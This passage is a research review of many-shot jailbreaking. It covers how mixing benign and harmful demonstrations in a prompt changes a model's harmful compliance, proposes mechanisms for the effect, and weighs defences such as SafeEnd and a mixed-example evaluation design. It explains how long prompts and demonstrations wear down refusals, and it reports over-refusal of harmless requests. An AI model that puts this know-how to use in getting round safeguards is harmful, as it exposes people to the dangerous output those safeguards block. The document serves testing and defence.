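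Padding raised refusal rates in some models and lowered them in others. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without padding and nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew, but the paper reports its final rate inconsistently, as about 10% in the abstract and half the original rate in the results. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at moderate lengths and more near its context limit. GPT-5's refusal rate was very high and did not fall with more padding, but its tests on benign tasks stopped at 10,000 tokens.

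Fewer refusals did not lead to more completed harmful tasks. At 200,000 tokens of context, Grok 4 Fast could no longer do even the harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range in which its refusals increased. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of those refusals.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests more recent models, though its contexts do include harmful material. It reports that 15 leading models generally refused openly harmful requests but were less likely to refuse when they had to piece the harmful aim together from scattered fragments, particularly in longer contexts.

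Longer prompts can also make a model refuse harmless questions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested questions that rest on a false assumption, where a good reply would correct the mistake. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, declined to answer 0% of them at 2,000 tokens, 14% at 16,000, 70% at 64,000 and 90% at 128,000. If the requests had been harmful, the same rise in refusals would have counted as a large safety improvement under a refusal judge.

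The same caution applies to Llama-3.1-8B's fall below its zero-demonstration baseline, because Dai and Patel ended every prompt with a harmful request. Ending some of those prompts with a harmless request instead would show whether the model had become more careful about harm or just less willing to answer.

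## Why benign examples could push either way

Adding benign demonstrations lowered harmful compliance in Llama and Gemma, raised it in OLMo's SFT version, and did little or nothing in GPT-OSS and the finished OLMo. Dai and Patel recorded only the models' outputs, and they leave the mechanism open. Benign demonstrations might make a model more cooperative in general, give it no new information, serve as evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking, or just take attention away from the rest of the prompt. These four explanations lead to different predictions, although more than one could be true of the same model.

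### General cooperativeness

If any helpful answer makes a model more willing to help, benign demonstrations should cause amplification. This account fits OLMo after SFT but not after DPO, and it can't be the whole explanation for Llama and Gemma, whose compliance fell. It could still be part of it, because β₂ measures only the net effect. A model could become more cooperative and still refuse more often if something else outweighed that change.

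Dai and Patel also tested a more explicit sign of cooperation. In one set of prompts, every demonstrated reply, benign or harmful, began with the same sentence saying the assistant could help. Compared with prompts without that sentence, compliance was 9 to 16 points higher in Llama and OLMo, unchanged in GPT-OSS, and 19 to 23 points lower in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the sentence may have made Gemma more cautious or disrupted how it normally begins an answer.

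The increase in Llama and OLMo may have come from copying an agreeable opening rather than from the models becoming more cooperative. A model that copies such an opening has already started to comply and may continue. The opening sentence also appeared in the harmful demonstrations, so the test can't show what the benign ones contributed.

### Surprise

A demonstration may change a model's behaviour only to the extent that it differs from what the model already predicted. A safety-trained model already answers harmless questions, so only the harmful demonstrations should change its behaviour. The harmful-count hypothesis rests on this reasoning and predicts that benign demonstrations have no effect. The finished OLMo model's behaviour fits that prediction, at least when the benign demonstrations come first.

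Research on grammar gives the idea some independent support. After encountering a sentence such as "The girl gave the boy the ball", people are more likely to use the same structure, especially when the structure was unexpected. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) reports that language models show this pattern too. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains that learning from prediction errors would produce it, because a less expected example causes a larger update. If a recent structure merely stayed active in memory, it shouldn't matter how surprising it was. Choosing a sentence structure is very different from deciding whether to refuse, though, so this is only background evidence.

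The prediction of no effect also depends on which benign requests the prompt contains. If a model tends to over-refuse some of them, helpful answers to those requests are surprising, and the account predicts amplification even though those demonstrations are harmless.

Dai and Patel's fixed-total experiment with OR-Bench, whose harmless requests sound harmful, gives only indirect evidence. With eight demonstrations, the evidence that Llama's compliance varied between mixes was much weaker when the benign ones came from OR-Bench (p of about 10⁻¹⁵) than when they came from UltraChat (about 10⁻⁶²). Both tests used the same number of replies, so compliance probably varied less with OR-Bench. This could be because benign demonstrations that sound alarming affect the model a little more like harmful ones do. But the gap narrowed with more demonstrations and had reversed by 128, and Gemma showed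 no similar pattern.

### A parallel in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning provides a clearer test of the surprise account. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rephrased harmless requests to make a safety-trained model more likely to refuse them. They then fine-tuned three small models on the rephrased requests, paired with their original harmless answers. Llama-3.1-8B refused 34% of the rephrased requests before fine-tuning and 2% afterwards.

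The change carried over to harmful requests. An automatic judge scored replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.13 after fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data, 2.82 after the rephrased data and 4.64 after openly harmful data. Harmless examples therefore barely weakened the model's refusals when it already handled them well, but weakened them considerably when they contradicted its usual behavior.

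Wang and colleagues also rephrased the same 100 requests to four different degrees. The model initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four sets, and its harm scores after fine-tuning were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. The answers were identical in all four sets, so only the degree of surprise can explain the trend. However, they ran each set only once, and the middle two scores are close.

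Surprising examples alone weren't enough to weaken refusal broadly. When the features that triggered refusal always appeared in the same place, the model could learn to ignore them there, and it afterwards failed to refuse only 5% of harmful requests. When the same features were spread through the text, it failed to refuse 69%, although the initial refusal rates were similar (94% and 91%). A surprising example therefore seems to affect refusal in general only if the model can't account for it with a narrower rule. In-context learning may have a similar limit, which would fit Anil and colleagues' finding that demonstrations on a single topic didn't carry over to another.

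Ordinary harmless data offset some of the damage. When Wang and colleagues added up to 2,000 ordinary examples to 1,000 rephrased ones, the average harm score fell from 2.47 to between 1.53 and 2.43. Yet in all but one of these mixtures, at least 79% of harmful requests still got a reply without a recognisable refusal.

Benign training data may only hide misbehaviour that it seems to remove. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful conversations and code with undisclosed security flaws. Training on the flawed code alone makes the model give malicious or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Models trained on mixtures containing up to 90% flawed code gave such answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the prompt resembled the training data by requiring the answer as Python code,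 a model trained on only 20% flawed code gave them 22% of the time.

If mixed prompts work similarly to fine-tuning, benign demonstrations could lower the average compliance rate but leave it high for requests that closely resemble the harmful demonstrations. Dai and Patel report a single rate for all their test requests, so this pattern would not be visible in their results. The comparison is limited, though, because fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model's parameters over many steps.

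### Inference about which assistant is speaking

A model may also treat the conversation so far as evidence about what kind of assistant is taking part in it. The idea comes from a more general theory of in-context learning in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). A document usually follows a consistent plan. A biography, for example, tends to give a person's name, then their nationality, then their occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer that plan, which Xie and colleagues call a latent concept. A list of example names and nationalities triggers the same inference, so the model completes the next name with a nationality.

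For refusal, the latent concept could be the type of assistant. Suppose there are only two candidates: a cautious assistant, which refuses harmful requests, and an unrestricted one, which answers everything. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the assistant is the unrestricted one:

odds after the demonstrations = odds before × R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

Each R is a likelihood ratio, the probability of that demonstration if the assistant is unrestricted divided by its probability if the assistant is cautious. A harmful demonstration has a ratio far above 1 because a cautious assistant would almost never produce it. If a benign demonstration is equally likely from either assistant, its ratio is exactly 1, and adding more like it has no effect.

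But small differences compound. If each benign demonstration has a ratio of 0.98, a difference no one could notice by reading a single benign exchange, then 32 of them multiply the odds by 0.98³², or about 0.52. That is close to the effect of 31 benign demonstrations in the regressions for Llama and Gemma.

A ratio of 0.98 could come from the requests alone. Suppose 2% of the requests in conversations with unrestricted assistants are harmful, and almost none are in conversations with cautious ones. A harmless request is then 0.98 times as likely in a conversation with an unrestricted assistant as in one with a cautious assistant. The replies could also contribute, for example if cautious assistants write more politely. Similarly, Dai and Patel suggest that for Llama and Gemma, benign demonstrations reinforce the persona of a "helpful and harmless assistant", even though their subjects have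 nothing to do with safety.

The ratio could also be above 1. If the cautious assistant refuses 2% of harmless requests and the unrestricted one answers them all, each helpful answer slightly favours the unrestricted assistant. The ratio is then 1/0.98, and 32 demonstrations multiply the odds by 1.9. This account most naturally predicts attack dilution, but a model that has learned to associate caution with over-refusal could show amplification instead. These figures are illustrative because Dai and Patel didn't measure how strongly a model associates particular replies with particular kinds of assistant.

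The simple version of the account can't explain why the order of the demonstrations matters, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. It also makes the effect grow too fast as demonstrations are added. At a ratio of 0.98, 64 benign demonstrations would multiply the odds by 0.27, whereas the regression for Llama gives 0.48. This comparison is rough, because the regression's form builds in some of the levelling off in the effect. Giving less weight to older demonstrations would help with the first problem, and giving less weight to each one as their number grows would help with the second.

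### How much evidence is there for the Bayesian account?

Xie and colleagues proved that, in a simplified artificial language, a model that fits its training data perfectly will identify the right concept from enough examples, provided the information in each example outweighs the confusion from stringing unrelated examples together. Benign demonstrations contain very little information that separates a cautious assistant from an unrestricted one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model would tell the two apart. It also doesn't cover safety training.

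Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of Dai and Patel's models. They asked it whether it would say certain statements, after up to 128 examples with answers that fitted a persona such as a narcissist or a psychopath. Their formula for the model's belief in the persona is:

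log odds = b + γN^(1−δ)

- b is the log odds before any examples.
- N is the number of examples, all of which fit the persona.
- γ sets how much evidence the examples provide.
- δ is a discount that makes each further example count for less. (Bigelow and colleagues call it α, but it isn't the α in the power law for many-shot jailbreaking.)

The formula gives an S-shaped curve, in which the model's answers change slowly at first, then quickly, then level off. Across five personas, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with data the researchers hadn't used to fit it. They could also shift the curve by adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads), which had the same effect as changing b.

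Those prompts contained examples of only one persona, so they don't show how a model weighs mixed evidence. Bigelow and colleagues also describe considering only two alternatives, the persona or its absence, as a limitation. A mixed prompt could suggest a third possibility, such as an assistant that is unrestricted only on certain subjects.

A good fit doesn't prove that a model is doing Bayesian inference, either. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted four formulas to small models trained on artificial data. When they used all the data, a Bayesian formula fitted about as well as a power law and the other two formulas. It did best only when they fitted the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, with an average error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law.

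Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They concluded that post-training made harmful behaviour less likely at the start but just as easy to learn from examples. In Bayesian terms, it changed the prior odds but not the likelihood ratios. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that training raised the curve without changing its slope.

A change in the prior alone doesn't explain what happened to OLMo. It would alter how often the model complies in general, but DPO, or the data that came with it, also changed the effect of each benign demonstration. If the Bayesian account is right, this stage must have changed how strongly OLMo associates ordinary helpfulness with an unrestricted assistant. One possible reason is that the SFT version may have refused more harmless requests, which would make a helpful answer stronger evidence of an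 unrestricted assistant. Comparing the over-refusal rates of the SFT and DPO versions would be an easy first check.

### Activation drift and implicit fine-tuning

Harmful demonstrations also change a model's activations. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of a prompt. They first ran harmful and harmless requests without demonstrations and used the activations to draw a two-dimensional map on which the two kinds of request lie in different regions. Then they put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a harmful request and checked where it fell on the map.

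With one demonstration, the request was still among the harmful ones, which the models normally refuse. It moved steadily away from them as the number of demonstrations increased, and with 16 it was on the harmless side. This fits the idea that each demonstration weakens refusal a little. But two dimensions show only a small part of what a model computes, and the prompts also got longer with each step, which could explain some of the movement.

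Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as implicit fine-tuning. In their view, reading the demonstrations changes the activations in roughly the same way as briefly training the model on them would. They express this as:

Z*(x) = Z(x; θ − (η/N) · Σ∇Lᵢ)

- Z(x; θ) stands for the activations for request x in a model with parameters θ, and Z*(x) for the activations after the demonstrations.
- ∇Lᵢ is the gradient for demonstration i. Subtracting it from the parameters makes that demonstration's answer more probable.
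- η is the size of the training step.
- N is the number of demonstrations, all of them harmful.

The formula describes a training step that would have a similar effect, but the parameters don't change. Chen and colleagues say their derivation proves the equivalence, but it assumes small steps and leaves out the smaller terms, so the equivalence is better treated as an approximation.

They don't apply the formula to mixed prompts, but the extension is short. N becomes N_h + N_b, the number of harmful demonstrations plus the number of benign ones. If the model already expects the benign answers, their gradients are close to zero and they contribute nothing to the sum. They still count in the N that divides it. The update is therefore:

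η × N_h/(N_h + N_b) × the average harmful gradient

If the update is proportional to φ, the fraction of demonstrations that are harmful, adding 24 benign demonstrations to 8 harmful ones would cut it to a quarter. Benign demonstrations could then dilute an attack just by counting towards the average, even if they contain no evidence against it.

The same averaging prevents the formula from explaining why more harmful demonstrations have more effect, which was its original purpose. When all the demonstrations are harmful, the fraction is 1 whether there are 2 of them or 256, so the effect would grow only if η grew with N. The paper's formula for ordinary fine-tuning avoids this problem by adding up the gradients without dividing by N. But under that formula, benign demonstrations with zero gradients would have no effect, as the surprise account predicts.

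Bigelow and colleagues' discount offers a way between the two. In their formula, N examples supply evidence in proportion to N, which the model then discounts by N^δ. If benign demonstrations supply no evidence but do count towards the discount, the total becomes:

evidence = γN_h/(N_h + N_b)^δ

With δ = 0 this is the plain sum, and with δ = 1 it is the average. For values in between, adding harmful demonstrations increases the evidence and adding benign ones dilutes it. If δ is 0.5, for example, 16 harmful demonstrations supply 4γ of evidence and 64 supply 8γ, but 16 harmful and 48 benign ones together supply only 2γ. This combination of the two models is speculative, but Dai and Patel's data would be enough to test it.

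No version of this formula can explain why Llama's compliance fell below its level with no demonstrations, because weakening the effect of the harmful demonstrations can at most bring compliance back to that level.

The map also suggests how benign demonstrations could have the opposite effect. If a request is more likely to get an answer when its activations resemble those of a harmless request, a long run of harmless conversation might shift its activations in that direction too. Repeating the measurement with benign demonstrations added would show whether they reduce the shift or increase it.

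### Shared attention

Each attention head in a model divides a fixed total weight among the tokens it can read, so longer prompts leave less weight for each token on average. In a simplified case where a head gives equal weight to 32 harmful demonstrations and the test request, each gets 1/33 of the total. Adding 32 equally weighted benign demonstrations reduces each share to 1/65. The harmful demonstrations' combined share falls from 97% to 49%, and the request's from 3.0% to 1.5%.

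The harmful demonstrations and the harmful request have each lost about half of their attention weight, and the result depends on which loss matters more. If the demonstrations lose influence, the attack becomes weaker (attack dilution). If the model gives the request too little attention to recognise it as harmful, it refuses less often (amplification). Real attention heads don't divide their weight equally, and a model could be more vulnerable to one loss than the other.

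Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that refusal-related activation weakened as harmless reasoning grew longer. Such weakening would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that essays and meaningless filler could weaken refusal when the prompt began with an adversarial instruction. Dai and Patel didn't measure attention or activations, so we don't know whether either kind of loss occurred in their prompts.

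The shared-attention account is hard to disprove as long as it allows benign examples to either raise or lower compliance. It does predict that neutral text would have the same effect if it attracted as much attention as the benign demonstrations. Llama's compliance fell below its baseline, which already counts against the account, because taking attention away from the harmful request should have raised compliance.

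### Copying a format while refusing

Models can learn from demonstrations and still refuse. Dai and Patel showed this by starting every demonstrated reply with a fixed opening and checking how often the models copied it. One opening was neutral ("Answer:"), and the other said that the assistant could help. The main test used 32 benign and 32 harmful demonstrations.

When Llama refused, it still copied the neutral opening 86.9% of the time and the helpful sentence 51.5% of the time, so about half of its refusals in the second case began by offering help. OLMo behaved similarly but copied less often. Gemma almost never copied either opening when it refused (0.1% or less), but when it complied, it copied the helpful sentence 52.1% of the time. GPT-OSS usually gave a standard refusal without the opening.

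In Llama, imitation and refusal are clearly separate. With 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations, it copied the neutral opening in at least 86% of its replies, while in matching prompts without the opening, it complied less often than with no demonstrations. Its caution therefore wasn't a sign that it had stopped responding to the examples, which still strongly influenced how it wrote. This counts against the simplest version of shared attention, in which a long prompt weakens the effect of all the demonstrations. The harmful ones could still have lost influence, because the opening also appeared in the benign ones and Llama could have copied it from those.

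Dai and Patel interpret Gemma's behaviour as an override. They argue that once the model decides to refuse, it discards the format it has learned and may stop attending to the demonstrations altogether. The first claim fits the results well, but the second goes beyond them. Gemma may drop the format because it learned fixed refusal wordings in training that leave no room for an opening. Its decision to refuse must also depend on the demonstrations, because it complied far more often with some mixes and orders than with others.

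Whether a model copies the demonstrated opening when it refuses also doesn't explain the direction of the benign effect. Llama often copies it and Gemma rarely does, yet both show attack dilution, the protective effect of benign demonstrations, at similar strength. GPT-OSS, like Gemma, rarely copies the opening, but it shows no attack dilution.

### Predictions and findings

The table compares the four accounts with the results for prompts that put the benign demonstrations first.

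| Account | Predicted effect of adding benign demonstrations | Results that fit | Results that don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cooperativeness | Amplification | OLMo after SFT; possibly GPT-OSS | Attack dilution in Llama and Gemma; no clear effect in OLMo after DPO |
| Surprise | No effect, or amplification if the model tends to refuse the harmless requests | OLMo after DPO and in its finished version; the fine-tuning results of Wang and colleagues | Attack dilution in Llama and Gemma; amplification in OLMo after SFT, unless it often refused ordinary requests |
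| Inference about the assistant | Usually attack dilution, but amplification if the model associates caution with over-refusal | Llama and Gemma, including Llama's fall below its baseline | Nothing outright, but it needs a different likelihood ratio for each model and doesn't explain where these come from |
| Shared attention | Attack dilution if the harmful demonstrations lose weight; amplification if the harmful request does | Either direction, so the results for Gemma and for OLMo after SFT are both possible | Llama's fall below its baseline |

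## Using mixed examples to test and defend models

Dai and Patel leave open whether developers could use benign demonstrations to protect a model from harmful ones. Benign demonstrations weakened the attack on Llama and Gemma, but the protection was small for the amount of text required and depended on where that text was placed. The other two models did not show this benefit. In a separate study, one refusal demonstration placed after the request protected models far better, though nobody has reported testing it against an attacker who knows about it.

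### What it would cost to protect a model with benign examples

In Dai and Patel's regression, 31 benign demonstrations bring Llama's compliance down from 50% to about 35%. Cutting the odds of compliance by the same factor again would take 1,023 demonstrations in total, and compliance would still be about 23%. At up to 2,000 characters each, those demonstrations could fill roughly 500,000 tokens, four times Llama-3.1-8B's context window. The equation may not hold that far out, but it suggests that each further reduction in compliance requires many more demonstrations.

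The company running the model also controls only part of the prompt. It can easily put benign exchanges before everything the user sends, but the harmful demonstrations are then still closest to the request, where they usually have the most influence. Benign exchanges would probably protect the model better if they came between the harmful demonstrations and the request, but an attacker who writes the whole false dialogue and the request as one message leaves no gap for them.

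A developer would have to check the effect on every model, and probably on every new version, since the effect changed during OLMo's training. The developer would also have to check whether the added exchanges make the model refuse harmless requests.

### Harmless examples alongside safety instructions

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added three examples to a written safety instruction. One version of the instruction gave the model the role of a safe assistant, and the other gave it the task of answering safely. The examples were either harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, or refusals. The researchers sent 520 harmful requests, each combined with six known jailbreak techniques. None of these techniques used harmful demonstrations, so the study measures how examples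 affect safety in general and can't show whether harmless examples dilute the effect of harmful ones.

The table gives the change in the share of safe replies, in percentage points, compared with the same instruction without examples.

| Model | Role, harmless examples | Role, refusals | Task, harmless examples | Task, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
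| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |

The researchers conclude that examples strengthen the role instruction and weaken the task instruction, but the evidence that they strengthen the role instruction is thin. The average gain reported for the role instruction leaves out the reasoning model, while the average loss for the task instruction includes it. With all five models, the role instruction gained 0.1 points from harmless examples and lost 0.9 from examples of refusals. Across all four sets of test requests, the average change was negative for both instructions with both kinds of example.

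The differences between models are more informative than the averages. With the task instruction, the same three harmless exchanges made Qwen3-8B safer by 4.7 points and Qwen-7B less safe by 21.2 points. Example refusals were no more dependable, so even showing a model exactly the right behaviour can make it less safe.

### Adding examples when a prompt looks risky

A test from September 2026 comes closer to Dai and Patel's question because its attacks did contain harmful demonstrations. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues tested models that take images as well as text, adding five examples between the user's context and the final request. They call these examples benign, but each one paired a harmless answer with an image altered to attack the model, so the examples aren't benign demonstrations in the sense used here.

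On Qwen3-VL-8B, these examples cut the success rate of image attacks from 57.7% to 38.1%. Refusals paired with ordinary images cut it to 43.0%. The first kind also lowered the model's average score on ordinary image tasks from 72.1 to 70.3.

To reduce that side effect, the researchers trained a detector to estimate the risk of each input. The system passed low-risk inputs through unchanged, added the examples to uncertain ones, and refused the riskiest outright. Attack success fell to 25.6%, and the score on ordinary tasks recovered to 71.5. Used alone, the added examples lowered attack success more than outright refusals did, to 34.9% compared with 46.8%.

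When the attacker also tried to fool the detector, the attacker's success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.8%, which undid about two thirds of this improvement. A more robust detector lowered the rate to 40.8%. The researchers warn that a fixed set of examples may work less well when the harmful demonstrations cover many topics.

### Refusal examples and written warnings

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes In-Context Defense, a way to defend a model with refusal demonstrations. The developer collects harmful requests, sends them to the model without any attack so that it refuses, and puts these exchanges before every user's query.

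That did little against a long attack. When Anil and colleagues tried it on Claude 2.0 with 205 harmful demonstrations, the attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. A written warning cut the rate to 2%. According to Maginative's trade-press article *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows*, one of the two changes the warning made to the prompt was an opening paragraph telling the model that the coming question might try to trick it.

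The warning may have worked better than the example refusals because a warning can name the attack, whereas a few refusals only add a different pattern to a prompt that already has a much longer one. But the two defences also differed in wording and in how they changed the prompt. The comparison covers one model from 2023, so it doesn't show that warnings generally work better than examples.

Choosing examples to suit the attack might also help. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that searches up to 50,000 safety examples for relevant ones. Four safety examples in the prompt reduced average attack success to below 10% across Llama 3.1, Qwen and Mistral models. The attacks imitated jailbreaks already in circulation, so it is unclear how well four examples would work against hundreds of harmful demonstrations.

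### One refusal after the request

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen and colleagues describe a defence called SafeEnd, which adds one exchange to the end of the prompt, after the user's request. In this exchange, a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences. SafeEnd uses the same exchange for every model and attack.

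The table shows the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench requests, in percent. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged whether each reply was unsafe. The middle column shows results with the researchers' version of In-Context Defense, which inserts ten safety examples.

| Model | No defence | In-Context Defense | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 55.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 34.0 | 3.5 |
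| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 9.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 9.8 | 4.2 |

Two training-based defences left the attack success rate on Llama at 25% and 28%. SafeEnd also worked against two attacks that build up over several turns of conversation. With SafeEnd, their success rate was zero on all four models, even where an attack had succeeded every time against GPT-4o without a defence.

The paper isn't consistent about how many harmful demonstrations these figures involve. Its main results give 32, but a later passage reports 22.0% for Qwen with 32 demonstrations and 39.5% only at the end of a test that went up to 256. The same passage reports Llama's 63.5% at 64 demonstrations, so the main results may show each model's worst case over the whole range. With SafeEnd, neither model exceeded its rate in the table at any number of demonstrations from 32 to 256.

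### Can one example outweigh hundreds?

In these tests, the exchange worked as a defense only when it was in the right place. Chen and colleagues moved the same exchange around in Llama's prompts. Attack success was 58.0% with the exchange at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle of the harmful demonstrations, and 4.2% with it after the request. Anil and colleagues had also put their refusals first, which may be why the refusals had so little effect.

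Chen and colleagues attribute the strength of a single refusal to safety training. They think training maps many different harmful requests to a narrow region of the model's activations that leads to refusal, so one refusal exchange pushes the model strongly towards that region. But that explanation implies that the same exchange should also have worked well at the start.

A second problem is that their formula adds the refusal's effect to the activations at the user's request, even though SafeEnd's text comes after the request. Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so the added text can affect only what follows it, including the reply. A simpler explanation is that the refusal comes just before the model's answer, and the model continues in the same way.

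The final position is the closest of the three to the reply and the only one after the request. Putting the exchange between the last harmful demonstration and the request would help to separate these two factors. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues put their refusals there and saw a much smaller improvement, but they used different models and attacks.

### Harmless requests and running costs

SafeEnd caused few extra refusals of harmless requests, even though placing a refusal right before the reply could easily make a model refuse everything. On XSTest, a set of requests that sound harmful but aren't, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and Qwen's from 19.3% to 19.7%. On a second set, OKTest, Llama's rate rose from 8.0% to 8.4% and Qwen's from 1.6% to 3.2%. One of the training-based defences raised Llama's rate on XSTest to 28.0%.

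Scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, conversation and long documents fell by at most 0.7 points in any of the four models. This also suggests the models were still answering the user's request. If they had replied to the added exchange instead, Llama Guard might have rated the replies safe, but the models would have done badly on the mathematics problems.

SafeEnd also adds little delay. With 64 demonstrations in the prompt, it added about 0.05 seconds to a reply from Llama, while In-Context Defense, which uses ten examples, added 0.3 seconds. The training-based defences took 4.2 and 5.5 hours to train. A company can also use SafeEnd on a model whose parameters it can't access.

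The paper doesn't report testing a harmless request after a series of harmful or mixed demonstrations, where an added refusal might make the model refuse. It also doesn't report an attack designed around SafeEnd, although the exchange is fixed and public. Chen and colleagues call for tests with more adaptive attackers. Until someone runs them, the low success rates apply only to attackers who don't know about the exchange.

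### What a test with only harmful examples misses

Many-shot tests usually use only harmful demonstrations in the prompt. Dai and Patel call this incomplete because it can't show whether harmless conversation changes how a model responds to harmful requests. Such a test would have underestimated the risk for OLMo's SFT version, which showed amplification.

A test with only harmful demonstrations can miss a weakness and make a model seem safe. When Kim and colleagues used the adversarial role instruction, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers after eight benign demonstrations but none after eight harmful ones.

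Mixed prompts shouldn't replace the usual test, though, because on their own they would make models that show attack dilution, such as Llama and Gemma, look safer than they are.

### Designing a test with mixed examples

A better test would vary the numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations independently. An evaluator could pair 0, 4, 16 or 64 harmful demonstrations with 0, 4, 16 or 64 benign ones, which gives 16 combinations. The combination with no demonstrations is the baseline. The three with only benign demonstrations show whether these affect refusal on their own.

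Nine of the combinations contain both harmful and benign demonstrations, and the evaluator should run each of these in at least three orders: harmful last, benign last and random. Prompts with benign demonstrations also need versions that replace those demonstrations with neutral text of the same length. Making these versions for the benign-only prompts, and for the harmful-last and benign-last orders of the mixed prompts, brings the total to 55 conditions. Running 200 test requests once in each condition produces 11,000 replies, about a quarter of the number used in each of Dai and Patel's regressions.

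Neutral prose used as filler differs from a conversation in both layout and content. Kim and colleagues' meaningless questions and answers kept the layout but removed the content. Using both kinds of filler would show whether the layout matters. The longest prompts should also stay well below the model's context limit, because some models behave differently when their context window is nearly full.

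Each reply needs separate judgements of whether the model refused and whether the text is harmful. Wang, Yang and colleagues measured both, and the results didn't always agree. The reasoning version of Pangu-Embedded-7B refused 86.2% of plain harmful requests, but only 75.0% of its replies were safe. At least 11% of the replies were therefore both refusals and unsafe, unless the judge made mistakes. People should also check the judge's verdicts on a sample of replies from every condition.

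Some prompts should end with a harmless request, to separate greater caution about harm from a general reluctance to answer.

The analysis has to allow for the same requests appearing in every condition. For each order, an evaluator could fit a mixed model such as this one:

logit P = β₀ + uᵢ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1) + β₃ log(N_f + 1)

- P, N_h and N_b have the same meaning as in Dai and Patel's regression.
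- uᵢ is the starting level of request i.
- N_f is the number of blocks of neutral text, each as long as one benign demonstration.

If β₂ and β₃ are equal, the benign demonstrations have the same effect as other text of the same length. If β₂ is lower, their content protects the model. Multiplying each of the last two terms by log(N_h + 1) and adding the products to the equation would show whether either effect depends on the number of harmful demonstrations.

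A test with more requests can detect smaller effects. Suppose a model complies about half the time in each of two conditions, and the correlation between its results on the same requests is 0.5. With 50 requests, a difference would have to be at least about 14 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. With 200 requests the threshold is about 7 points, and with Dai and Patel's 1,404 it is under 3.

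Researchers can use the same prompts to test a defence by running every condition with and without it. The most useful prompts for testing SafeEnd would mix harmless and harmful demonstrations and then end with a harmless request.
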